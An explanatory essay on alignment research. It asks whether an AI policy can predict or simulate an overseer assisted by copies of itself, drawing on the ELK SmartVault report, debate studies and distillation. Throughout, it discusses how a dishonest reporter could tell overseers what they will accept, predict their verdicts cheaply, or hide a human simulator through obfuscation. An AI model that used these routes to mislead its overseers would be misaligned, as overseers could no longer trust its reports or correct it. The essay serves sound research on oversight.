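# Can an AI system model an overseer that is assisted by copies of it?

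## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Suppose an AI model writes a forty-page report on whether a factory's new cooling system is safe, and a human has to decide whether to accept it. The human isn't an expert on cooling systems, and checking every calculation would take weeks, so the human gets help from five copies of the same model. One copy redoes the arithmetic, and the others look for flaws and explain in plain language what they find. The human reads all this, asks follow-up questions, and accepts or rejects the report.

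In scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, people use AI systems to help them supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge alone. One worry is that the supervised model has learned to write whatever the human will accept, true or not. One reply is that a human assisted by five copies of the model has more computing power than the single copy that wrote the report. According to this reply, the model therefore cannot simulate everything its judge will do, and telling the judge what they want to hear would take more computing power than the model has.

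### Oversight with the help of copies

The *policy* is the trained system under oversight, treated as a rule that turns inputs into outputs within a fixed limit on computation. The *assisted overseer* is a human, or a procedure standing in for one, who judges the policy's outputs with help from copies of the policy. The *verdict* is the overseer's final score, label or approval, as distinct from the deliberation that led to it. In the factory example, the verdict is one word, "accept" or "reject", reached after hours of work by a person and five models.

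*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) expresses the same idea with the notation Amp(M), which stands for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In one of the eleven proposals, Amp(M) then oversees M. M can take the human's place in some fixed fraction of cases, which is why the definition above allows for a stand-in.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give a more recent version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They describe a debate in which two copies of a model compete to point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. Their example is a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but if a second AI picks out a few lines as faulty, a human can quickly tell whether they are. The goal is feedback as good as a human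 could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. Shah and colleagues say that for debate to succeed, it must be harder to avoid getting caught in a lie than to refute one.

Researchers have started to try such set-ups on people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about little-known technologies, and asked non-experts which statement was right. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before they read a debate to 57.6% after (random guessing would give 50%). It did not improve when a single instance argued unopposed for one answer. Developers can also use the arrangement in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model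 both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, so that author and critic shared weights. The judge was a weaker AI model rather than a human.

Help from a model may also make a human worse at the questions where oversight matters most, those the model gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked at questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model had answered incorrectly. Panels of three unassisted people answered 36.7% of these correctly, compared with 20.6% for panels whose members saw candidate answers from Sonnet. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause, and Sonnet was not being trained under these people's oversight. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a human assisted by copies knows everything the human and the copies know separately.

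### The SmartVault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes precise the worry that an AI system might tell judges what they want to hear. The report, from the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. An AI system operates the building's locks, sensors and other devices. The system's core is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that the camera would show next. Humans look at the predicted footage and judge whether the outcome is good. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage humans would like.

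Some action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. One might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a tampered camera that still shows the real one, and the footage would look perfect in either case. But to predict what a tampered camera would show, the predictor must in some sense have worked out what happened. So Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the system, a *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

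Engineers would train the reporter on easy cases, because they do not know the answers to the hard ones and so cannot label them. They can collect easy cases by, for instance, letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious. Humans label these cases, and the engineers hope that a reporter that gets them right will also answer the hard ones honestly.

Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* answers with what the system has worked out. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while a human thinks in rougher terms, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and converts them into the human's terms. A *human simulator* works through the footage and the actions as the overseer would, and reports the overseer's conclusion whether or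 not it is true. Christiano and colleagues describe this as the difference between what the human *should* believe and what the human *would* believe.

To see why both get a perfect score, write truth(x) for the right answer about a situation x, and human(x) for the answer that a human would give. The training labels are all of the form human(x). The engineers have chosen situations in which the human is right, so on every training example

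human(x) = truth(x).

Neither the direct translator, which outputs truth(x), nor the human simulator, which outputs human(x), makes errors on the training set, assuming the predictor has also got the easy cases right. They differ only on situations outside the training set, such as a theft behind a well-doctored camera, where human(x) is "yes, the diamond is there" and truth(x) is "no". Training only compares answers with labels, so both reporters get the same score. If the human mislabelled some examples, the human simulator would fit the labels better than the direct translator, because it would copy those mistakes.

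The name "human simulator" is slightly misleading. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a commentary on the report, points out that such a reporter may have learned to reason for itself in roughly the way humans do, because that was easier than learning to read the predictor's internal concepts. It would then mislead people about the doctored camera without planning to, and it need not want to look good to anybody.

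Christiano and colleagues examine several remedies, including giving the humans AI assistance so that they can label harder cases correctly. To fit the new labels, the bad reporter must reproduce the conclusions of a human working with AI assistants rather than a human alone. Elsewhere in the report, they consider penalizing the reporter's computation time. The argument discussed here combines these two ideas and makes the assistants copies of the system itself.

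### The argument in numbered steps

1. The policy has a budget of computation, C, for each output.
2. The overseer consults n copies of the policy, each of which spends its budget C, and adds the human's own thinking, at a cost h. The overseer's deliberation therefore costs nC + h, which is more than C.
3. To mislead the overseer reliably, the policy must compute the verdict that a false answer would receive.
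4. To compute the verdict, the policy must simulate the overseer.
5. Therefore the policy cannot reliably mislead the overseer.

In premise 4, *simulating* the overseer means reproducing its deliberation step by step to get its exact verdict. The argument relies on the assumption that this takes at least as much compute as the original deliberation. In the factory example, n is five, so the model would need more than 5C to simulate the overseer, but it has only C. Simulating even one copy in full would use all of the model's compute, leaving none for writing the report.

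Premise 2 holds only if the copies do substantial work. Five copies that each answer a short yes-or-no question could easily use less compute in total than writing the report did. The budget C also covers only running the policy. Training it takes far more compute than C, and what the policy learned about the overseer's habits in training doesn't count against C. The conclusion is about reliable misleading. A policy that lies at random will sometimes succeed, and one that is honestly mistaken about the cooling system can mislead everyone without knowing it. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish misalignment, where a system gives answers that it knows to be incorrect, from mistakes.

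Both reporters fit the labels, but if the argument works, a simulator of the assisted overseer would no longer fit in the budget. That would rule out the simulator, which Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report trying to defeat. It would not guarantee a direct translator, since training might produce a reporter that is neither.

### Simulating, predicting, deceiving, flattering

To *predict* the verdict is to estimate it by any means, with some rate of error. A lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for twenty years can often predict how a case will go without simulating the judge's every thought. Everyday speech treats the two words as near-synonyms, but the argument depends on the difference. Premise 4 is about simulation, which takes as much computation as the deliberation itself, whereas a prediction can take almost none.

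Deceptive and sycophantic policies are also easy to confuse. A *deceptive policy* gives answers that it represents as false when it expects the overseer to accept them. This requires both some internal record of the truth and some expectation about the verdict on that particular answer. A *sycophantic policy* shifts its answers towards what the overseer will rate highly, with or without any plan to mislead. Human raters tend to favour answers that agree with their own views, as Shah and colleagues note, and tired or careless raters may assume that longer answers are better. A policy trained on such ratings can drift towards long, agreeable answers without representing any of them as false. The human simulator doesn't quite fit either description, since it may not aim to please anyone and may never use what the predictor has worked out. Premise 3 covers misleading in general, so whether to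 accept it depends partly on which of these policies one has in mind.

The last term, *one-way function*, comes from cryptography and means a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. A printed telephone directory is similar, because you can find a person's number in seconds, but to find out whose number you have, you must search the book entry by entry.

One-way functions matter here because they allow a party to have information without being able to use it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An AI that observes the scrambled text has, in a sense, everything it needs to recover the original, but cannot feasibly do so. Whoever scrambled the message already knows the original. So one party can know something that another, with five times the computing power, has no practical way to find out. The advantage can belong to either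 the policy or the overseer, depending on which holds the secret.

### Three positions

The first position accepts all four premises. It holds that an assisted overseer takes too much computation to simulate, so the AI system cannot follow a policy of telling the overseer what it wants to hear. The central idea is that a model cannot easily represent or simulate another model as large as itself. This idea appears in *a problem and three ideas*, a research post on training models to answer honestly, but the post measures difficulty mainly by the number of bits needed to describe a model, not by running time.

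The second position denies premise 4. On this view, a policy can predict the verdict well enough to mislead the overseer without simulating the deliberation behind it, so the sum nC + h is irrelevant.

The third position is that even a policy that predicts the overseer's verdict perfectly could not mislead an overseer that knows as much as it does, because it would predict only that its false answers will fail. Premise 3 makes computing the verdict necessary for misleading the overseer, but the argument matters only if a policy that managed this would then be in a position to mislead, which the numbered premises leave unstated. *Informed oversight*, an Arbital wiki entry, states the condition on the overseer's knowledge in terms of rewards. Let U(y) be the real value of an output y, and B(y) the reward that the overseer gives for it. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the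 policy, then maximising B(y) is equivalent, from the policy's perspective, to maximising U(y). The entry warns that this condition is difficult to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the policy.

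## The case that an assisted overseer is too costly to simulate

The SmartVault report makes the most detailed case that simulating its overseer would take a policy too much computation. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would produce the direct translator and not the human simulator. Labels cannot separate the two reporters, so the researchers looked at how each arrives at its answers, and one difference is how much computation it needs. They describe counterexamples to every method they tried, and the rival view draws on these. But they also say the counterexample to the method based on computation leaves much more hope than the ones before it.

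### Charging the reporter for computation

During training, an algorithm adjusts the reporter to make a number called the *loss* as small as possible. Normally the loss measures only how bad the reporter's answers are. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a charge for time, so that the algorithm minimises

loss from bad answers + λ × time taken to answer.

The constant λ sets how heavily time is penalised, and the illustrative code uses 0.1. If the direct translator takes one unit of time per question and the human simulator takes five, their penalties are 0.1 and 0.5. Neither gives bad answers in training, so the translator has the lower total loss and training should favour it. Some human error wouldn't change this. If the labellers get one example in a hundred wrong, and each error adds 1 to the translator's loss, its average total rises only to 0.11, still well below the simulator's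 0.5.

To explain why the simulator should be slower, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables, such as "a robber is in the vault" and "the alarm is ringing", with probabilities linking each variable to the ones it depends on. Going from causes to effects is easy, but *inference*, which here means working back from observations to their likely causes, can be very hard because there may be a vast number of possible explanations to compare.

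The human simulator must do inference in the human's whole model of the world, starting from the footage and the actions, to answer even one question about the diamond. The direct translator can look up the relevant variables in the predictor, which has already done inference in its own model to predict the footage.

Looking up answers in the predictor also takes computation. In a predictor with ten trillion variables, almost any question might require reading a large number of them. If simulating the human took the same amount of computation while the predictor grew, translation would eventually become slower than simulation, and the penalty on computation would favour the wrong reporter. So the method depends on simulation also taking more computation as the predictor grows.

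A stricter version also counts whatever parts of the predictor's computation the reporter uses. The predictor produces the footage last, after working out the events that lead to it. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips some hours later. An honest reporter can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. A human simulator must wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen rips, because that affects what the human believes. An assisted overseer also draws on the copies' findings, so a simulator would have to wait for even more.

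### Why the overseer has to grow with the system

A person who watches footage for an hour does the same amount of thinking whether the AI system is weak or strong. Suppose we could measure that thinking in units of computation, and it took h = 1,000 units. Simulating the person would then take ten times the budget of a system that has 100 units per answer, but 1% of the budget of a system that has 100,000.

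Now give the person ten copies of the system. For the weaker system, simulating the overseer costs 2,000 units, or 20 times its budget. For the stronger one it costs 1,001,000 units, or 10.01 times its budget. In general, the ratio of the simulation's cost to the policy's budget is

(nC + h) / C = n + h/C.

As the system grows, h/C shrinks towards zero, but n does not change. For an unaided human, n is zero, so a large enough system could simulate the human. The figures below are for a system so large that h hardly matters.

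| Copies | Cost of simulating the overseer | Share of the deliberation the policy could reproduce with its whole budget | Share if half the budget goes on the task itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 10C | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000C | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The argument is strongest when many copies assist the overseer and each thinks for as long as the policy does. It is weak when there is only one copy, because the policy could simulate nearly the whole deliberation if it did nothing else.

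The extra computation also has to be useful. A thousand copies that repeat the same check reach the same verdict as one copy, so a simulator would need to run only one. Christiano and colleagues show how help can make the simulator's job harder. In one of their set-ups, a human operates the vault and tries to fool another human who is watching. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. The operator knows that this is wrong and supplies the correct label. A reporter that reproduced the observer's thinking would get this example wrong, so a bad reporter has to check as many weaknesses as it can to keep a perfect score.

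If AI assistants help the operator, the operator can use tricks that no unaided human would understand, so the bad reporter must reason with everything an assisted human could know. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants honestly describe what they find, but this is a lot to assume when the assistants are copies of a policy whose honesty is in doubt.

Christiano and colleagues recommend training inputs that demand as much computation as possible from a bad reporter but are easy for anyone who knows what really happened. An encrypted message would defeat a bad reporter, but the predictor probably could not decrypt it either, so the direct translator would have nothing to look up. They have no general recipe for finding suitable inputs and would rely on highly skilled labellers to invent them.

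### An exchange about AI helpers

In the published comments on the report, Holden Karnofsky questioned one of its claims about what happens as the predictor grows. Karnofsky was on the board of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he would have won $15,000 in its contest for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) if he had not been on the board.

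Karnofsky asked about a different penalty, on complexity, meaning how much information it takes to specify a reporter. According to the report, the complexity of a human simulator depends only on the human's model of the world, whereas a direct translator could become more complex without limit as the predictor grows. Karnofsky pointed out that the human has learned as much as possible from AI helpers, which get more compute when the predictor does. The human's model, and therefore the simulator, should then become more complex too. He asked why the report's similar point about computation time did not also apply to complexity.

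One of the report's authors agreed that something similar applies, but gave two reasons for putting more weight on time. Overseers could plausibly keep finding harder computational problems as systems grow. It is less clear that they could keep finding more complexity, because there may be a fixed limit to how complex the best account of the world that humans can reach through science can be. The author also expected the assistants to share the predictor's parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, because giving them many parameters of their own would make training much longer. If so, the assistants may not add much complexity beyond the predictor's own.

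A thousand copies of the policy take a thousand times as much computation to run as one, but they all use the same parameters, and an instruction to run a model a thousand times is hardly longer than an instruction to run it once. So the argument that an assisted overseer is too hard to simulate has to be about running time. The bit-counting idea in *a problem and three ideas* gives it little support, because the policy already contains a full description of every copy.

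The reply's author also explained how an overseer could think for so much longer than the policy. The author expected that relatively few high-quality labels would be enough to rule out the bad reporters, so developers could spend an enormous amount of computation on each. Suppose the original training run involved a billion answers, each taking about C of computation. Ten thousand labels from an overseer with 1,000 copies would take ten million times C, which is 1% of the run. A billion such labels would take a thousand times as much computation as the run. Elsewhere in the report, Christiano and colleagues suspect that the reporter may need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those where an honest reporter is complex compared with the predictor. Using a thousand times as much computation per label as per answer is therefore practical only if that suspicion is wrong, or if a few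 very careful labels can rule out most of the bad reporters. The reply's author did not claim strong views on any of this and did not think that time and complexity differed in kind.

### Comparing answers across scenarios

An overseer can also make dishonesty require more computation by comparing answers across similar scenarios. Suppose two scenarios have nearly identical actions and footage, but tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first has probably been describing what a human could detect. The human simulator is vulnerable to this check because it picks the answer that would convince a human in each scenario separately.

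To pass, a bad reporter must give answers that are consistent with each other. It must answer about one scenario without knowing which others the overseer will compare it with, and if the overseer picks them at random, the number of possible combinations is exponentially large. Christiano and colleagues hope that at some point answering honestly becomes the least work. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the best-scoring reporter sometimes does something else but uses direct translation somewhere inside it as a shortcut, because engineers might be able to extract that part.

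They compare this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. A single prover can compute the most convincing answers using an amount of memory that grows only as a power of the problem's size, which limits the claims that the verifier can safely accept. If the verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate, their answers must be consistent whatever each is asked, and in general they cannot find consistent answers supporting a false claim even in exponential time. A reporter that answers questions about separate scenarios is in a similar position to the two provers. This is only an analogy, and no theorem establishes that a trained network would find consistent lying equally hard.

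Their worked example shows where the computational burden would come from. A robber is trying to steal the diamond. X is an innocent-looking feature of the system's actions, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, that often helps to corrupt the camera. When X occurs, the predictor correctly assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. The human doesn't know what X does and puts both chances at 1%, so they expect the diamond to look safe only about 2% of the time. When it does look safe, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations.

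The human simulator copies this reasoning. Over many scenarios with X, it reports tampering in about 25% and successful defence in about 25%, but almost never both in the same scenario. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of scenarios. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% and successful defence in 1%, with no such link between them. An overseer who tallies the answers can notice the simulator's odd pattern without understanding X.

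To hide the pattern, a bad reporter would have to find out in which direction the human's expectations about X are wrong. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several other scenarios with X before answering about this one. Ten scenarios would require ten extra runs of the predictor, and each run would take more compute as the predictor grew.

When ARC announced its contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it suspected that nobody could solve the problem with better data alone. It thought the most plausible surprise would be a way to make the loss reliably computationally hard to game, probably by using the AI itself to help calculate the loss, for example through consistency checks or by assisting the human. This is close to the first position, but ARC offered it as a direction for research and had no working method.

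### A reporter too small to imitate its overseer

Another comment under the report proposes that the large AI system build a small "mini-model" to answer the questions in its place. In each round of training, the large system can modify the mini-model, and it receives a loss based on how well the previous round's version performed. The engineers limit the mini-model enough to be confident that it is much less capable than the overseer, who may have AI assistance.

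If the large system built a human simulator, the small model would have to imitate the reasoning of something much bigger than itself, and would probably do it badly. To build a direct translator, the large system would only have to compress an understanding it already had. Shrinking the model that answers lowers the ratio of its computation to the overseer's, just as adding copies does. A small model with a budget of C/100 has a thousandth of the computation of an overseer with ten full-sized copies.

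The person who proposed this called it a rough stub and conceded that imitating the human in a small model might not be so hard. ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered the proposal. The small model might not have room for honest translation either, if answering a question means reading a large part of a huge predictor.

### Limits and prices on the policy's thinking

The argument depends on a limit on the policy's own thinking time. A model that can reason without a time limit could in principle work through everything a thousand copies would say. The limit therefore has to cover all the computation that goes into an answer, including any reasoning the model does before writing. Developers can relax the limit for difficult tasks, but the copies then need the same extension. If a policy gets 20C for a difficult report and its overseer's ten copies get only C each, the policy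 has twice as much computation as all the copies together.

Training must also favour less computation, through either a hard cap or a penalty for time. Under a cap of C, no reporter can simulate an overseer whose deliberation takes 10C, but the cap doesn't stop a simulator that fits under it, and it helps only if an honest reporter fits too. Under a penalty, a simulator that fits within the available computation can still lose to an honest reporter, as long as honest translation takes less computation than simulation. Even an overseer with a single copy could then be enough to steer training towards honesty. If translation takes more computation than simulation, the penalty favours simulation instead. And if a developer rewards only the overseer's approval, with no penalty for time, training does not favour an honest policy over one that simulates the overseer within its computation budget.

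## The case that a policy can predict the verdict without simulating the overseer

Replaying a six-week fraud trial would take another six weeks, but a journalist who has seen the defendant's signature on the forged invoices can say on the first morning how the trial will probably end. If the court convicts nine defendants in ten, someone who always guesses "guilty" without knowing anything about the case is right 90% of the time.

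The second position holds that the same is true of an assisted overseer. Premise 4 requires a policy to simulate the overseer, at a cost of nC + h, to compute the verdict V(x) on an output x. But a policy could instead use a cheap rule g, such that

g(x) = V(x) for all but a fraction ε of outputs.

We can't infer how much computation g needs from how much it takes to compute V exactly. How small ε must be depends on the misbehavior that has to go undetected.

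Some verdicts are much easier to predict than others that take just as long to reach. Suppose the overseer asks 1,000 copies to vote on a report and follows the majority. If 800 of them would vote to accept, running one copy predicts the outcome 80% of the time, and taking the majority of five predicts it 94% of the time. Suppose instead that the overseer accepts only if the number of objections is even. Someone who has run 900 of the copies can't predict the verdict better than chance. No sensible overseer would use this rule, but some real deliberations resemble it, such as a long calculation where one wrong digit changes the result.

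### How early the outcome becomes clear

Models that debate each other often keep their initial answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions. A member's final choice matched its initial one in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, depending on the make-up of the committee. Asking each member once, with no debate, would therefore usually have given its final choice. Models may change their choices more often on questions that have a right answer, because an argument can reveal it.

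On questions that mostly do have right answers, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates among five copies of a model with a simple vote on the copies' first answers. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1% across seven benchmarks, the best form of debate 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. To explain this, they model each copy as holding a weight for every possible answer and adding one to an answer's weight whenever a peer gives it. Suppose a copy has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then hears from one similar peer, who gives the right answer with probability 0.6. Its expected belief afterwards is

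0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

A process like this is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. If debates work this way, a policy can estimate what its copies will conclude on average by answering the question itself. But a single debate can still move either way, and the martingale model includes only the peers' answers, not their arguments. People do respond to arguments. The rise in accuracy that Carro and colleagues measured means that at least 16% of the human judges' verdicts changed after they read a debate.

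Whether an AI judge needs to deliberate also depends on the subject. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small models judge whether answers were correct, once in at most 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) and once with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. In mathematics, 8 of 13 judges were more accurate with the shorter limit. On general reasoning, 8 of 13 were more accurate with the longer one, and one judge's accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 71% to 95%. The judges were given the correct answers, so judging mathematics was largely a matter of comparing two numbers, whereas an overseer assessing a new cooling system has no correct answer to compare against.

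Even when reasoning helps, much of it may come after the model has reached its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching the answer they eventually gave. Skipping those tokens would roughly halve the computation a simulation needs, but that would help little if the policy had to simulate an overseer assisted by ten copies of it.

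Some signals appear earlier but are less specific. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) showed that a model's internal state before it writes anything predicts whether its reasoning on a mathematics problem will succeed. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) found a similar result after a few tokens of reasoning, though prediction was less accurate on harder questions. Predicting that the reasoning will succeed is different from predicting the answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for the answer itself and found that, on tasks that need explicit steps, it emerged only one step before the end. One of these tasks was parity, the odd-or-even problem in the voting example.

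### Four counterexamples from the SmartVault report

Christiano and colleagues tested their own ideas with a game. A "builder" proposes a method for training an honest reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that method would produce a dishonest one. The situation has to be possible but need not be likely, so the counterexamples show that a method can fail but are little evidence of how often it would.

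Penalizing computation may fail to favor honest translation over human simulation if the training cases are easy. Working out everything a human could infer about the world would be intractable, but a human simulator needs to do only as much inference as the training questions require. If that amount stays fixed while the predictor grows, honest translation eventually becomes slower than simulating the human. *ELK Proposal*, a post about making an AI do part of its thinking inside a simulated human, raises the same problem.

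Giving the human copies of the system was supposed to keep the system from modeling the overseer, because the overseer's computation would grow with the system's. But on an easy case, a human with ten copies gives the same label as a human alone. A reporter that predicts the unaided human gets these cases right with a fixed amount of computation, however much the copies use. The same reporter would do badly on cases where the copies change the human's mind, so developers need to include enough of those in training.

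The robber counterexample, which comes closest to the second position, concerns the stricter penalty, which also counts the parts of the predictor's computation that the reporter uses. Under this penalty, a reporter does best to follow the predictor's computation from the beginning and answer as soon as it can. An honest reporter would stop once it had found good reason to think the diamond will be safe, but a dishonest one can also stop once it has found good reason to think the human will *believe* the diamond is safe.

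Predicting the overseer's verdict can take less computation than finding the truth. In one hypothetical case, a robber first tampers with a camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and he will go through with the theft only if nobody could ever notice. When he tampers with the camera, it is still uncertain whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already clear that the human won't believe he has. A dishonest reporter, which predicts what the human will believe, can therefore answer "safe" immediately, while an honest one has to work out whether the theft happens.

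The dishonest reporter can predict the human's verdict just by knowing that the footage will contain no trace of the theft. It doesn't need to predict what the human will think at each moment, because no way of investigating the footage would reveal the theft. The same is true if a thousand copies study the same footage. The copies make the verdict harder to predict only if they might notice something the robber overlooked, or if they can examine something besides the footage, such as the plan that led to the tampering.

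The counterexample to giving the human AI assistance depends on a difference in how the predictor and the human learn. Engineers train the predictor by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, whereas humans learn through explanations, experiments and arguments, even when AI assistants do most of the work. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train, so with the same amount of computation, the predictor could end up with knowledge that no assistant can convey to the human.

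For example, a plan might exploit this gap by using an obscure property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. A reporter that reasons with the best picture of the world available to an assisted human would get a perfect score in training but miss this tampering. If the overseer has no concept of the attack, a policy can predict approval without simulating the overseer's deliberation, because nobody will ask about the tampering.

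Christiano and colleagues also consider searching for whatever model of the world makes the best predictions and having the human adopt it. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case the human could not use it to say whether the diamond is safe. They call the gap between gradient descent and human science only superficially plausible, and say someone might yet show that groups of humans can learn anything gradient descent can.

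Their last counterexample concerns the consistency checks. In the example of the innocent-looking feature X, a dishonest reporter would have to learn which way the human was wrong to hide the odd pattern in its answers, and running the full predictor more times would take a lot of computation.

If the human's model of the world has size N and the predictor has size 10¹²N, a much smaller model, of size 2N, might already be good enough to spot the human's mistake. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, ten runs of this one take one fifty-billionth of the compute of a single run of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They also call the argument "very far from watertight" and think that some check may well give honesty a large advantage.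 An assisted overseer may provide such a check. If the copies can spot most of what the predictor can, a model only slightly better than the unaided human will no longer be enough to fool the overseer.

### A simulator that nobody can recognise

If a policy can predict the verdict with little computation, developers might still hope to detect this by looking inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes several proposals of this kind. They concern a reporter, which is trained to answer questions about what a model knows. A reporter that simulates a human must contain some description of how humans think. Developers could therefore train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, or measure how much they must change the reporter to make it a good predictor of humans. If the second model needs little training or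 the reporter needs little change, the reporter is probably a simulator.

ARC's counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. Programmers can make a program's workings extremely hard to follow without changing its outputs. Many researchers think it plausible that a very strong version of this, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, is possible. ARC says that nobody could then do essentially anything with a reporter except run it, and that weaker obfuscation would defeat each of the proposals. It would be easier for a second model to learn about humans from scratch than to extract that information from the reporter. Training that penalises recognisable simulators could then produce an obfuscated one.

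This counterexample assumes that simulating the human is so much simpler and faster than honest translation that even an obfuscated simulation keeps the advantage. The first two positions disagree about whether this holds for an assisted overseer. If it does, developers cannot rely on finding a copy of the overseer inside the policy.

In another family of proposals, a second model compresses the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. A dishonest compressor could compute what the human would believe and store that. But the simplest way to do this involves going through every possible world, and ARC was not sure a feasible version exists. ARC expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate the human in others.

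### Training one model to replace the overseer

The proponents of assisted oversight provide another argument for the second position. *Distillation* means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a larger or slower system. Several plans for assisted oversight rely on it, including *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, introduced. It repeats two steps:

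1. A human answers questions by breaking them into subquestions, giving these to copies of a model M, and combining the results. This assisted human is the Amp(M) of the earlier sections.
2. M trains on the questions and final answers, learning to give in one go the answer that Amp(M) reached in many steps.

Once M improves, Amp(M) improves too, and the cycle repeats. In one experiment, the task was to apply a given shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. To find where an item ends up after 20 shuffles, Amp(M) asks one copy of M where it is after ten, and another where that position leads after ten more. M is trained only on the question and the final answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei say that training discards the breakdown into subquestions, and that the procedure M learns will generally not mirror it. M therefore predicts the assisted human's answer without simulating the process that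 produced it.

M learned this and four other toy tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Each answer from Amp(M) took between three and ten calls to M, and the trained M gave most of the same answers in one. This reduction in calls can also compound over rounds. If every answer uses five copies, and each copy has learned to do the work of five earlier ones, then after four rounds one call to the model does the work of 5⁴ = 625 calls to the original. The extra computation happens during training, which does not count toward the policy's budget C.

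In imitative amplification, one of the proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, developers train M to imitate Amp(M), which also oversees M during training. If the imitation succeeds, M has learned to predict its own overseer.

Recent systems apply distillation to debates between language models. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained single models on debates among five copies of a model. The resulting models were 4.8% better than a single agent without this training, and only slightly worse than a full debate. For *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 8,500 discussions between AI judges. It outperformed specialised judges of up to 70 billion parameters on four benchmarks. JudgePanel writes out an imaginary panel discussion before each verdict, so it is closer to simulating a panel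 with little compute than to predicting the verdict directly.

Reward models rely on the same assumption. A *reward model* learns from an overseer's past scores to score new outputs, so that developers don't have to consult the overseer about each one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei expected that in many important applications, developers would learn a reward function from the assisted human and train M to maximise it. The SmartVault report includes a similar step, distilling an assisted human's scores into a reward model.

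This creates a problem for anyone who holds the first position and also plans to train with such a reward model. If a small model can predict an assisted overseer's verdicts well enough to train a policy, a policy at least as large can presumably learn to predict them too. Otherwise, developers have to run the full deliberation for every score, which is practical only if a few very careful verdicts are enough for training, as one of the SmartVault report's authors hoped.

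### How far compression can go

The best reply is that distillation is approximate, and its errors are concentrated on false answers. To mislead the overseer, a policy has to predict the verdict on these answers, but they may be rare in training, and the overseer may examine them with unusual care. A model that agrees with the overseer on 99% of ordinary outputs may have learned only that ordinary outputs are fine. In AgentArk, the average gain from distillation was 4–6% on familiar kinds of problems and 1–3% on unfamiliar ones. A pilot study by Luo and colleagues also found that training only on final answers can lead to overfitting, with limited generalisation. This counts against the kind of prediction that takes the least compute, which learns verdicts without the reasoning behind them.

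AgentArk and JudgePanel also kept only discussions that ended in the correct answer, so their models learned to be right about as often as a group, or more often than larger judges. To get a false answer accepted, a policy most needs to predict when the group will be wrong, and neither system learned to do that. Measurements of how well one model predicts another's mistakes provide separate evidence.

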